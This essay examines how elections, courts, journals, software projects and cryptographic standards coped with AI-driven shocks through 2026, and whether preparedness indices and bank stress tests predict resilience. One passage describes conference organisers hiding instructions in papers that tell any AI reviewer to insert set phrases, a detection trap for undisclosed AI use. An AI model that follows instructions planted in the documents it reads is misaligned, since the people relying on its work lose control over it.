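This calculation would be wrong if AI also changed what happens after the cash arrives. Convincing new rumours might keep depositors withdrawing money even after the bank had enough, and the 95% would then no longer hold. If AI-driven job losses had left the bank with loans that nobody could repay, even cash that arrived in time might not save it. Economists can diagram the steps of a bank run and argue about which ones AI will change, but they have no well-tested diagram for a gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems.

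## How institutions have coped with AI-driven shocks so far

AI has already put several institutions under strain, so we can examine their responses directly instead of inferring them from cases such as bank panics or rockets. These shocks were moderate, but they give us figures that most arguments about resilience lack, such as how long a court, a software project or a government takes to change its rules.

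### Elections

Countries with about half the world's people were due to vote in 2024, and that January the World Economic Forum's panel of experts ranked false information as the worst global risk of the next two years. The same month, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Within three weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law already banned AI voices in such calls. It later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

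Little else happened on the scale people had feared. Kapoor and Narayanan looked at 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world and found that half weren't meant to deceive. For example, Venezuelan journalists used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from their government. People could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

By the US midterms of November 2026, campaigns were using AI far more. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 political ads that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI by early September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported 220 ads and at least $137 million in spending by mid-October. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026),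 a short Nieman Lab item, cited a figure of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

That ratio implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024. Deepfakes also spread without paid promotion, but the 2024 elections had too little AI advertising to justify citing them in 2025 as proof that elections can cope with it.

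Laws requiring campaigns to label AI content were the most obvious preparation, and they did little. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos had no disclosure. The videos ranged from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) blame the missing disclosures on laws that vary by state. Some states have no such law, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's. Without labels, researchers can count only the ads they recognise as AI, so the most convincing fakes are the most likely to be left out.

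Nobody yet knows whether the ads changed votes. Ordinary campaigning seems to change very few. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of about zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. Conversation with a chatbot may be more persuasive. In an experiment before the 2024 election, published in *Nature* in 2025, likely Trump voters who talked to an AI that argued for Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video ads in earlier elections. But the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, so the effect may not be as large among voters who can ignore it.

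Even an effect too small for an ordinary survey to detect could matter, since about 7,300 votes in three districts decided which party controlled the House of Representatives in 2024. Researchers will therefore be almost as likely to find no effect in 2026 if the ads swing a few close races as if they do nothing (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

Vote counting was better protected because years of worry about faulty voting machines and foreign hackers had already led to wider use of paper records. More than nine in ten American votes now leave one. A fake video can't alter a ballot, so officials could still check a disputed count. Other defences in place in 2024 were gone by 2026. In 2025 the federal government stopped funding the centre through which election offices shared warnings of cyberattacks, and disbanded the FBI task force on foreign influence.

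The midterms are therefore decent evidence that AI advertising doesn't stop a country from holding an election, but much weaker evidence that voters still judge candidates by what they really said, which is also part of what elections are for.

### When writing costs nothing

AI puts a different kind of pressure on courts, journals and software projects, which have to read what strangers send them. The effort of writing used to keep many hopeless submissions away. Let c be the cost of preparing a submission, v its value to the sender if it succeeds, and p its chance of success. It is worth sending if

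p × v > c

or, in other words, if p is greater than c/v. If a company pays $1,000 for a report of a security flaw and a plausible report takes $100 worth of work, people will send one only if they think it has at least a 10% chance of being right. If AI cuts the cost to $1, a 0.1% chance is enough.

The curl project, whose free data-transfer program runs on billions of devices, had a similar experience. From 2019 it ran a bug bounty, which paid more than $100,000 for 87 real flaws. In earlier years more than 15% of reports described real flaws, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, partly because people were submitting plausible nonsense written by AI. Volunteers had to read at least 20 reports on average to find a real flaw, instead of six or seven. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, closed the bounty at the end of January 2026, which reduced v in the formula to just the credit for finding a flaw.

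The curl project still works, in that it accepts reports and repairs flaws. AI has even helped it do so. In September 2025 a researcher sent it a long list of possible flaws that AI tools had found, and the project made about 50 fixes as a result. By April 2026 Stenberg said that good reports had largely replaced the nonsense, but they arrived so fast that they took up hours of his day. This is harder to deal with because a project can't sensibly punish people for finding real flaws, as it can for sending junk.

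Courts have mostly responded to AI-fabricated citations by adding penalties. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing six cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of rulings worldwide on such fabrications. Before the spring of 2025 he was finding about two a week, and by that autumn two or three a day. The database had more than 1,200 cases by April 2026, about two thirds of them American.

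Dozens of American judges now require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output. England's High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who cite fictitious cases risk prosecution for contempt, after one claimant's lawyers relied on 45 citations, 18 of which didn't exist. A judge in Alabama decided that fines weren't working and removed three lawyers from a case. A lawyer in Oregon had to pay about $110,000 in sanctions and costs.

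A penalty f for a bad submission changes the condition to

p × v > c + (1 − p) × f

With the $1,000 reward and $1 cost, a penalty of only $100 raises the chance of success needed to make a submission worthwhile from 0.1% to about 9%, nearly where it was before AI. This works only if somebody catches the bad submissions and can punish the sender. Many people in Charlotin's database represented themselves, so they had no professional licence to lose. Some may also have had good claims that they couldn't have put in writing without AI.

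In court, each side gains by exposing the other's false citations, which gave courts a useful defence long before AI. That defence doesn't protect courts from errors by their own staff. In July 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations or facts. Both later told the Senate that someone in their office had used AI to draft the rulings. Lawyers in the two cases noticed the errors, but only after the rulings had been issued.

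Scientific publishing lacks such opponents and relies on reviewers who are usually unpaid. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. After the 2025 conference, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, searched 4,841 of the accepted papers and found at least 100 invented references across 51 of them. At least three reviewers would normally have read each paper. The organisers replied, reasonably, that a false reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong. The 51 papers are only about 1% of those searched, but the search covered just one kind of error, which software can find easily.

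Meanwhile, some reviewers were using AI to write their reviews. Pangram Labs, another detection company, judged that AI had written 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference. The organisers of a third conference, ICML, hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers who had promised not to use AI. The instructions were for any AI system to include certain phrases in its review. The organisers caught about 500 reviewers this way and rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted.

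Some institutions have made it harder to submit work. Since October 2025, arXiv, the preprint server that most computer scientists use, has refused computer science survey articles and opinion papers unless a journal or conference has already accepted them. This shifts some of the reviewing to journals, which also have too many submissions.

Good writing has also become less useful as a sign of good work. A study of about two million preprints, published in *Science* in December 2025, found that researchers who began using AI to write produced between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a worse chance in papers written with it. An editor who had learned over 20 years to trust polished prose would now judge papers less well by relying on that experience.

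On the whole these institutions kept working, but the burden fell mainly on readers and volunteers. The institutions took about two years to adapt their rules, and some of the rules close a channel that honest people also used.

### The outages of November 2026

Software companies also face a flood of real flaws that AI has found, which they have to repair before criminals exploit them. In the week of 11 to 17 November 2026, a series of large failures made people wonder whether the repairs themselves were causing harm. The table draws on *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), written for the Associated Press.

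| Date | What failed | Cause the organisation gave | Evidence that repair of AI-found flaws caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365, including email | Partly a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer | None; Microsoft didn't say what the fix was for |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) network | A malfunction | None |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's payments | A software bug that affected its hardware | None |
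| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update | None |
| 17 November | A classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | "Scheduled routine maintenance" | The director of national intelligence blamed security patches |

The last row is the only case in which an official linked a failure to AI. In October, after AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, officials told organisations to update urgently. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did not "come back up" after the patching and that this had happened at the NSA. The NSA mentioned only maintenance. The two accounts are compatible, since installing patches is maintenance, but only Clayton connected the failure to AI.

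The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The companies said much the same, and Microsoft added that AI did not cause its failure. McMillan (2026), in *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, describes exhausted staff installing a huge number of patches, which makes mistakes more likely everywhere. But McMillan also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, who considered the FAA a separate case because its systems are ancient.

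The timing of the outages alone is weak evidence that they had a common cause. After the Microsoft and FAA failures, reporters covered problems such as Marriott's broken sign-in page, which might not have made the news in a quieter week. Rushed repair probably caused one of these outages and may have contributed to others.

More outages of this kind could even mean that organisations are responding sensibly. Suppose a hospital can install a security patch immediately, with a 5% chance that it will shut down the hospital's computers for a day, or test it for ten days first, which cuts that chance to 1%. An attack through the unpatched flaw would shut the computers down for ten days. The table shows the expected downtime, using invented figures for how quickly attackers strike.

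| Chance of an attack on each unpatched day | Install at once | Test for ten days first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1.2 hours | 0.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 1.2 hours | 12 hours |

The hospital should test patches first when attackers are slow, but install them at once and accept more failures when attackers are fast. Attackers are probably getting faster, because, as Grantham-Philips and colleagues note, Google reports that criminals use AI to work back from a patch to the flaw it repairs. If patches also arrive ten times as often, the expected downtime from installing them will be ten times as long, even if the hospital makes the right decision every time. The model also leaves out the danger that many hospitals may install the same faulty patch on the same morning.

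The affected institutions were resilient but not robust. Their services were disrupted, but all of them recovered. More than 450 million people use Microsoft 365, so a great many couldn't send or receive email. The FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, its longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan's customers had to wait for their money. Preparation seems to have helped most in aviation, where controllers keep planes on the ground if they can't trust their systems. Passengers missed their connections, but the procedure protected their safety.

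### Flaws in the internet's encryption

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which nearly all of these services rely on. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models and reported them to the US government, but have not named the algorithms. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public.

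Before two computers can exchange secrets, they usually have to agree on a key while an eavesdropper may be listening. The common methods depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve this problem and a related one involving elliptic curves. No such computer exists yet, but the prospect led governments to look for other ways to agree on keys.

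The American standards agency, NIST, began an open competition in 2016, and cryptographers spent years attacking one another's proposals. In 2022 two researchers broke one promising candidate in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three replacement standards in August 2024. Two rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the third relies on different mathematics.

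When AI companies found weaknesses in the existing cryptographic standards, a replacement was ready. The companies say the new standards rest on different mathematical principles and don't share the flaws. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes these methods as protection against quantum computers. They also help against AI because both threats target the same part of the system, and engineers can replace that part without redesigning everything around it. In this respect, preparing for quantum computers produced more general resilience than its designers intended.

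Governments had also been speeding up the switch before December. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order earlier in the year had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, that Google was aiming for 2029, and that new purchases for national security systems must meet the new standards from 1 January. By late 2025, more than half of the human web traffic to Cloudflare, a large internet company, used post-quantum methods to agree on keys. But few websites had begun to change their digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a software update.

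Anthropic and OpenAI, which have money and skilled engineers, now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Otto quotes a security executive who expects the most trouble at critical infrastructure and other organisations with few resources. The NSA also tells operators in its guidance to decide what to do about equipment they can't patch.

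### What the old encryption's record was worth

This episode is an unusually clean test of the argument from survival. In its statement, Anthropic describes best practice in cryptography as trusting systems that have survived repeated attempts to break them. The older methods had excellent records by that standard. They had been in use for decades, and breaking one would have made any mathematician famous. Yet the companies say the newly found weaknesses "have always existed".

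The record covered only attacks by people, and mostly attacks they published. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA, which says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, already knew what AI found. If it did, the public record was misleading even before AI, because a spy agency that breaks a code has good reason to keep that secret. If it didn't, AI quickly found something that decades of human effort had missed. Either way, an algorithm's age would have been a poor guide to how long it would last.

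The replacements could have the same problem. On 30 November, days before the joint statement, Anthropic published a theoretical attack related to the lattice standards. Outside cryptographers judged that it didn't threaten encryption in use, and NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards. But Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has a 20% chance of breaking the old methods within five years and a 5% chance of breaking the new ones. The chance of losing both is 1% if the two are independent, but 5% if any AI that could break the new methods could also break the old ones. Engineers can reduce the risk by using old and new methods together, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST also chose a backup in 2025 that doesn't use lattices.

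Whether the encryption has kept doing its job is hard to say. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the weaknesses to steal anything. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this danger. Let x be how long information must stay secret, y how long the switch will take, and z how long it will be before someone can break the old encryption. Some information will be exposed if

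x + y > z

Suppose a clinic's records must stay secret for ten years, the switch will take five, and an attack is 12 years away. The clinic will expose the records it sends in the last three years before the switch. If AI brings the attack forward to three years from now and the clinic finishes its switch in one, it will still expose eight years of records, because it sent seven years of them before the warning and can't protect any that someone has already copied. The clinic may not learn of any such failure for years, if ever.

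### A confusing warning

The institutions that had to warn the public coped less well than the standards did. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. The same day, it said in a joint statement with two other government bodies that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the faster switch. Cloudflare's chief executive told people to assume that both of the main older methods were affected, while a former NSA official said people were reading too much into the announcements.

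In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) call the announcements chaotic and say that even experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin fell sharply, and on 5 December an American official said that people didn't have to hoard food. The officials faced a dilemma, because naming the algorithms would have helped attackers as well as defenders.

Soghoian worries that the panic itself will do damage. He compares the coming switch to the year 2000 repairs without the years of planning and testing, and cites the FAA outage as an example of the damage network changes can do. So the cryptography shock could cause more outages, for the same reason that security patches do. He also notes that Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had already shut down cryptography research at the AI companies and wanted a first look at any future findings. This might keep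 dangerous results from spreading, but it would also make it harder for researchers to openly attack new algorithms, which is how the bad candidates were exposed during NIST's competition.

### From moderate shocks to severe ones

These four cases are weak evidence of resilience, because a fragile society would probably have got through shocks this moderate too. The shocks also overlap, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests, and nobody knows whether voters were misled or whether old secrets are safe.

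The cases are more useful for showing how long institutions take to respond. The regulator took less than three weeks to ban AI voices in robocalls, because an old law already covered them. Curl's founder closed the bounty two years after he first complained publicly about AI-written reports. The new encryption standards took eight years to develop, and the wider switch to them will take several more.

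How much these delays matter depends on how large the problem is at first and how fast it grows. If extra submissions double every six months, there will be 16 times as many after two years. If they take up 5% of a court's capacity at first, they will then take up 80%, which the court can just about manage. If they start at 10%, they will take up 160%, and an equally competent court will have a growing backlog. Courts had two years to deal with invented citations partly because the problem started small, and a severe shock might start much larger or double much faster.

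The cryptography case depended on a different kind of luck, because the companies that found the weaknesses wanted to warn the defenders and had somebody in government to warn. A criminal group or a hostile state with a similar model would have told nobody, and the years of work on new standards would have protected only those who had already switched to them. The case is good evidence about shocks that a cooperative developer discovers first. It also gives some support to the argument for having developers test models before release, since the warning came from such tests.

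These shocks are least relevant to a gradual loss of human control. Outages and citations to nonexistent cases are obvious. The closest example was the two rulings drafted with AI help, which the judges withdrew because lawyers noticed mistakes in them. If the drafts had been accurate, nobody would have complained, and the courts would have seemed to be working normally even though the judges were making slightly less of the decision themselves.

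## Whether stress tests and preparedness scores predict better than history

AI-driven shocks have been moderate so far. Rather than wait for a severe one to learn how a bank or hospital would cope, assessors can score its defences in advance, or simulate a shock and measure what happens. Both methods have been used for other kinds of shock. Health experts scored 195 countries' readiness for an epidemic shortly before COVID-19 appeared, and an American regulator ran a quarterly stress test on two giant mortgage companies until they failed.

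### The best-prepared country in the world

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019. Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It gives each country a score out of 100, based on 140 questions about how well the country could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average score was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5, and the United Kingdom came second.

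Patel and Sridhar point out in *Toward better pandemic preparedness* (2021) that two years later the United States had over 700,000 COVID-19 deaths, more than any other country. The United Kingdom had seven times the 20,000 deaths that its chief scientific adviser had called a good outcome.

Two countries are too few to discredit an index of 195, but early studies of many countries were also discouraging. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared the scores with COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so higher-scoring countries tended to have higher death rates. In a model that included the share of people aged 65 and over, the score did not predict death rates, while each extra percentage point of older people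 was associated with a death rate about 10% higher. The score also did little to predict how early a country found its first case, which depended mostly on air travel from China.

### Why age and missing deaths matter

Countries that are good at detecting disease also record more of their deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* puts the true number of COVID-19 deaths worldwide at three or more times the reported number, and the gap was much wider in countries that did little testing. Prepared countries also tend to be rich, so they have more old people, who were far more likely to die of COVID-19.

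Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which don't depend on whether a doctor diagnosed COVID-19. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had at American death rates:

ratio = excess deaths / Σ uᵢpᵢ

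Here uᵢ is the COVID-19 death rate for age group i in the United States, and pᵢ is the number of people in that age group in the country being compared. A ratio above 1 means the country did worse than the United States after adjusting for age.

The next table shows how much this can change. It compares two invented countries of ten million people each, using reference death rates of 1% for people aged 65 and over and 0.05% for everyone else.

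| | Prepared country | Unprepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 65 and over | 20% | 4% |
| Reported deaths | 18,000 | 3,000 |
| Excess deaths | 18,000 | 15,000 |
| Deaths expected at the reference rates | 24,000 | 8,800 |
| Ratio | 0.75 | 1.70 |

The prepared country did six times worse on reported deaths. Including unreported deaths nearly closes the gap, and also adjusting for age reverses it.

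Real data from 183 countries in 2020 and 2021 showed the same pattern. The correlation between the score and excess deaths was +0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths given the ages of their populations. After a further adjustment for national income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79.

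The result also depends on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of +0.52 between the score and the death rate early in the pandemic, across the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. The virus may have reached the best-connected countries first, before their other advantages had time to make a difference.

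### How far to trust the corrected result

The protective association disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. They note that those estimates rely more on reported deaths, which could undercount deaths in unprepared countries. But for countries with poor records, their preferred estimates also come from a model. The result therefore depends on how researchers estimate unrecorded deaths. Two members of the team, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, had worked on the index.

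*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, which found that trust mattered and preparedness scores didn't, also adjusted for age and under-reporting, using data from the same institute. It separately analyzed infection rates and the share of infected people who died, and adjusted for more characteristics, including altitude and body weight. Joseph Dieleman, who worked on that study, and his colleagues later argued that research on preparedness must account properly for national income. This is difficult because an extra $10,000 per person probably helps a poor country's health system much more than a rich one's.

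Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, put income on a logarithmic scale, used only scores from before the pandemic, and analysed 47 islands separately from 142 other places. Outside the islands, a score ten points higher predicted about 27% fewer deaths. The score did not predict deaths on the islands, which averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 elsewhere, because they could close their borders. The index had not accounted for border closure, one of the most effective defences against the pandemic.

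The most useful category in the index was the one least specific to disease, which covers how well a country is governed, how unequal it is, and how much people trust their government. In the analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, this category had a correlation of −0.59 with the death ratio, and it was the only one whose association held with all three sets of death estimates. Government effectiveness alone had a correlation of −0.60, compared with only −0.12 for whether a country practised its emergency plans. The United States had the best overall score, but among 57 high-income countries it ranked 30th in this category and 41st on deaths.

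These correlations are modest. If scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.39 means that a country in the top half for preparedness has a 63% chance of being in the better half for deaths, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. For government effectiveness, the chance is about 70% and the ratio is 2.4. The ratio for American banks that did badly in 1998 was about 1.6. The comparison is rough because the bank figure covers the worst third rather than half, but it doesn't suggest that a detailed score predicts far better than a record. Records were also informative about the pandemic, since governments that remembered SARS acted sooner.

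*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* questions whether failing to predict deaths proves that preparedness scores are invalid. A country can have good laboratories that its government doesn't use, so a score can be right about the laboratories and still be a poor forecast. An international panel quoted in the article wanted measurement to reflect "operational capacities in real-world stress situations", which is roughly what a stress test tries to measure.

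### A stress test built from the past

By mid-2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. A 1992 law required a new regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, to test whether each company had enough capital to survive ten years of severe stress. The regulator spent almost a decade designing the test, and experts called it state of the art. In 2002 the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

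Both companies passed in all 24 quarters that the test was in force, usually by a wide margin. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and they eventually needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, reconstructs what went wrong. The law required the regulator to base the scenario on the worst loan losses in any group of neighbouring states with at least 5% of the country's population. The regulator chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and assumed that house prices nationwide would move as they had in those states from 1984. It predicted how many borrowers would default using a statistical model fitted to loans made between 1979 and 1997, and never updated that model.

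| | In the test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in house prices from peak to trough | 11%, after rising for ten quarters | 18% |
| Default risk of loans with deposits under 10%, compared with deposits over 40% | About 4 times as high | 16 times as high, in data up to 2008 |
| Two-year default rate in 2008 | About 0.5% | About 2.5% |
| Loans made without full proof of income | Not in the model | About 10% of the companies' loans by 2005 |
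| Loans made after the test date | None | Those from 2007 and 2008 did the most damage |

The default forecast in the third row already uses the true path of house prices, so a harsher scenario alone would not have fixed the test. Borrowers and lending standards had changed, but the model still reflected the old ones. Refitting it every quarter would have cut the errors after 2006 by about half. Also adding credit scores and proof of income would have revealed a capital shortage about a year before the companies failed. Combining that model with the real fall in house prices would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006.

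Frame and colleagues acknowledge that a test severe enough to ensure the companies never failed might cost more than it was worth. The mild scenario therefore explains why the companies failed despite the test, but it isn't enough reason to condemn the test. The outdated model is harder to defend, though the law made any change slow and cumbersome by requiring the regulator to publish the whole test, down to every parameter.

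The 24 passes were also much weaker evidence than 24 independent tests would have been, because the same faulty model produced all of them. The test was in effect another record of past survival, since it measured whether the companies, with the borrowers of the recent past, could survive that period's worst regional housing slump.

### Bank stress tests since 2009

In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banking companies, and the Treasury offered capital to any that fell short and couldn't raise it elsewhere. Frame and colleagues think this offer was critical to the test's credibility. The Federal Reserve then made such tests annual, with new scenarios each year and a horizon of nine quarters instead of ten years.

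Some evidence suggests that the newer tests predict losses. In 2017 Thomas Philippon, Pierre Pessarossi and Boubacar Camara used European stress tests to estimate how sensitive each bank was to the economy. They then used those estimates to predict losses given what the economy actually did, and compared the predictions with the actual losses. The predictions were informative and about right on average, although the tests seemed to understate the danger in countries whose banking systems were already weak.

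A stress test can predict losses well and still miss which banks will get into trouble. Viral Acharya, Robert Engle and Diane Pierret found that banks that looked best capitalised on the regulators' risk-weighted measure did no better than others when Europe's debt crisis worsened in 2011. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the European test that July and needed a rescue in October. The test had measured Dexia's capital, but the bank was running out of short-term funding.

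Scenarios can also be too mild or too harsh. In early 2020 the Federal Reserve's harshest scenario had unemployment peaking at 10%, but actual unemployment reached almost 15% within months. That June, the Federal Reserve estimated that 34 large banks could lose between $560 billion and $700 billion on loans. They lost a small fraction of that, after the government had sent trillions of dollars to households and businesses. In 2022 the harshest scenario assumed very low interest rates, but rates rose steeply, and the resulting losses on bonds helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had grown so fast that its first test wasn't due until 2024, but passing the 2022 test would have shown little about its ability to withstand rising rates.

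Bank stress tests seem decent at estimating how much a bank would lose in a given economic scenario, but they can't predict which scenario will occur. Estimating losses from a given AI shock is harder, because nobody has decades of data on such losses to fit a model to.

### Scores for resilience to AI

Most current work on measuring resilience to AI goes back to a proposal that Jamie Bernardi and colleagues made in 2024. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, they expected restrictions on AI models to become less effective, so societies would also need to adapt. They described a cycle in which a society identifies and assesses a risk, chooses and carries out a response, and then starts again. A response can prevent a harmful use of AI, defend people against it, or repair the damage. For fraud, these could be checks on who uses a model, better spam filters, and refunds for victims. They consider a society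 resilient if it goes through this cycle well.

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, turn this concern into things one can measure. They sort indicators into three groups:

- Vulnerability is how exposed a society is to begin with, for example how much it relies on digital services.
- Coping capacity is what it can use straight after a shock, such as emergency services, medical stockpiles and people who can repair computer systems.
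- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security staff and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The prototype covers only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Job losses and a gradual transfer of decisions to AI are outside it.

Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia but didn't attempt an overall score, because they had no definition of adequate resilience to measure it against and many of their sources were rankings, in which a country can come first and still be unprepared. They still found specific gaps, including in medical stockpiles and in following good security practice across government. For biological risks, they relied partly on the Global Health Security Index, so the framework inherits some of that index's uncertainty. For cyber risks, they found no index with usable detail. They call the framework a preliminary input to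 risk assessment, which seems right, since no one has yet compared its indicators with how countries fare in an AI shock.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) extended the framework to companies that supply AI agents. A company adds to vulnerability when its agents spread into critical services. It adds to coping capacity if it gives customers tools to notice a failure and step in, and to adaptive capacity if it looks for faults and tells others about them. The paper applied these measures to Microsoft's public documents. Such documents can show that a company offers a way to stop an agent, but not whether a hospital's night staff know how to use it. Pandemic preparedness scores had a similar weakness because they relied on public information about what countries could do.

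Bengio and colleagues find that efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested, so there is little practice to measure yet. Simons and colleagues report that Bengio's group also argues that organisations tend to invest too little in resilience because the benefits are spread across society.

### Simulating the shock itself

There are still few published results from exercises that simulate an AI shock at a real institution. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA gathered more than 50 experts from government and industry to talk through a security incident involving AI, and it held a second exercise that September for financial services. The exercises helped produce a playbook on sharing information, but they weren't designed to measure how well any one institution would cope.

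The ECB's 2024 cyber resilience exercise is a closer model for such a test, though it didn't involve AI. The ECB told 109 banks to assume that a cyberattack had got past all their defences and damaged the databases of their main systems. All of them had to explain how they would respond, and 28 also had to restore systems and provide evidence that the restoration worked. The ECB concluded that the banks had recovery plans but needed to improve them.

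This scenario specified the damage but not how the attacker got in. It can therefore help test readiness for attacks nobody has foreseen, because a bank with ruined databases needs much the same repairs whether a person or an AI model found the weakness. It wouldn't show how the bank would cope if AI also made attacks more frequent, or if many banks needed the same specialists on the same day.

A benefits office could test itself in a similar way. To measure its robustness to a flood of false applications, its managers could add 1,000 forged applications to a month's real ones without telling the staff, then count how many forgeries got through, how many honest people the office wrongly rejected, and how long everyone waited. They could also switch off its AI system for a day and see whether the remaining staff could process urgent claims by hand. That would show whether the office had the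 same problem as the electricity company whose experienced operators had retired.

### What makes a test informative

Passing a stress test, like surviving past crises, is evidence of robustness only if fragile institutions are less likely to do it. Suppose, hypothetically, that robust institutions pass 90% of the time. If fragile ones pass 85% of the time because the scenario repeats a crisis they have already prepared for, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06. If a new kind of scenario cuts their pass rate to 30%, the ratio is 3.

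One way to find such scenarios is a reverse stress test, in which a bank starts from a loss it couldn't easily bear and looks for events that would cause it. For its 2026 test, the ECB asked banks to find geopolitical events that would cut their main capital ratio by at least three percentage points. A court could similarly estimate how many extra filings would double its waiting times, then judge how easily AI could produce that many. This method doesn't depend on past filings, but people will still miss causes they can't imagine.

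The exercise should measure what the institution did, in hours or errors, rather than the plan it wrote. Assessors also need to check their forecasts against real incidents, as researchers did with the pandemic scores. If the offices that restored their systems fastest in exercises also recover fastest from real attacks, assessors have some reason to trust the exercise. If they don't, the exercise needs to be changed. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac never made such changes to its model.

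Offices have to publish their failures too, or survivorship bias will return. Suppose the offices with pass rates of 90% and 30% each run the exercise three times and publish only passes. If the attempts are independent, almost every robust office will have a pass to publish, but so will 66% of the fragile ones, and the likelihood ratio will fall from 3 to 1.5.

A regulator may have to wait until a weakness is repaired before publishing it, because attackers could exploit it. The regulator can also publish the last test's results while keeping the next scenario secret, which makes it harder for institutions to prepare only for the test. A benefits office that admits it missed 400 of 1,000 forged applications in March and 150 in September gives the public better evidence than one that reports a pass both times.
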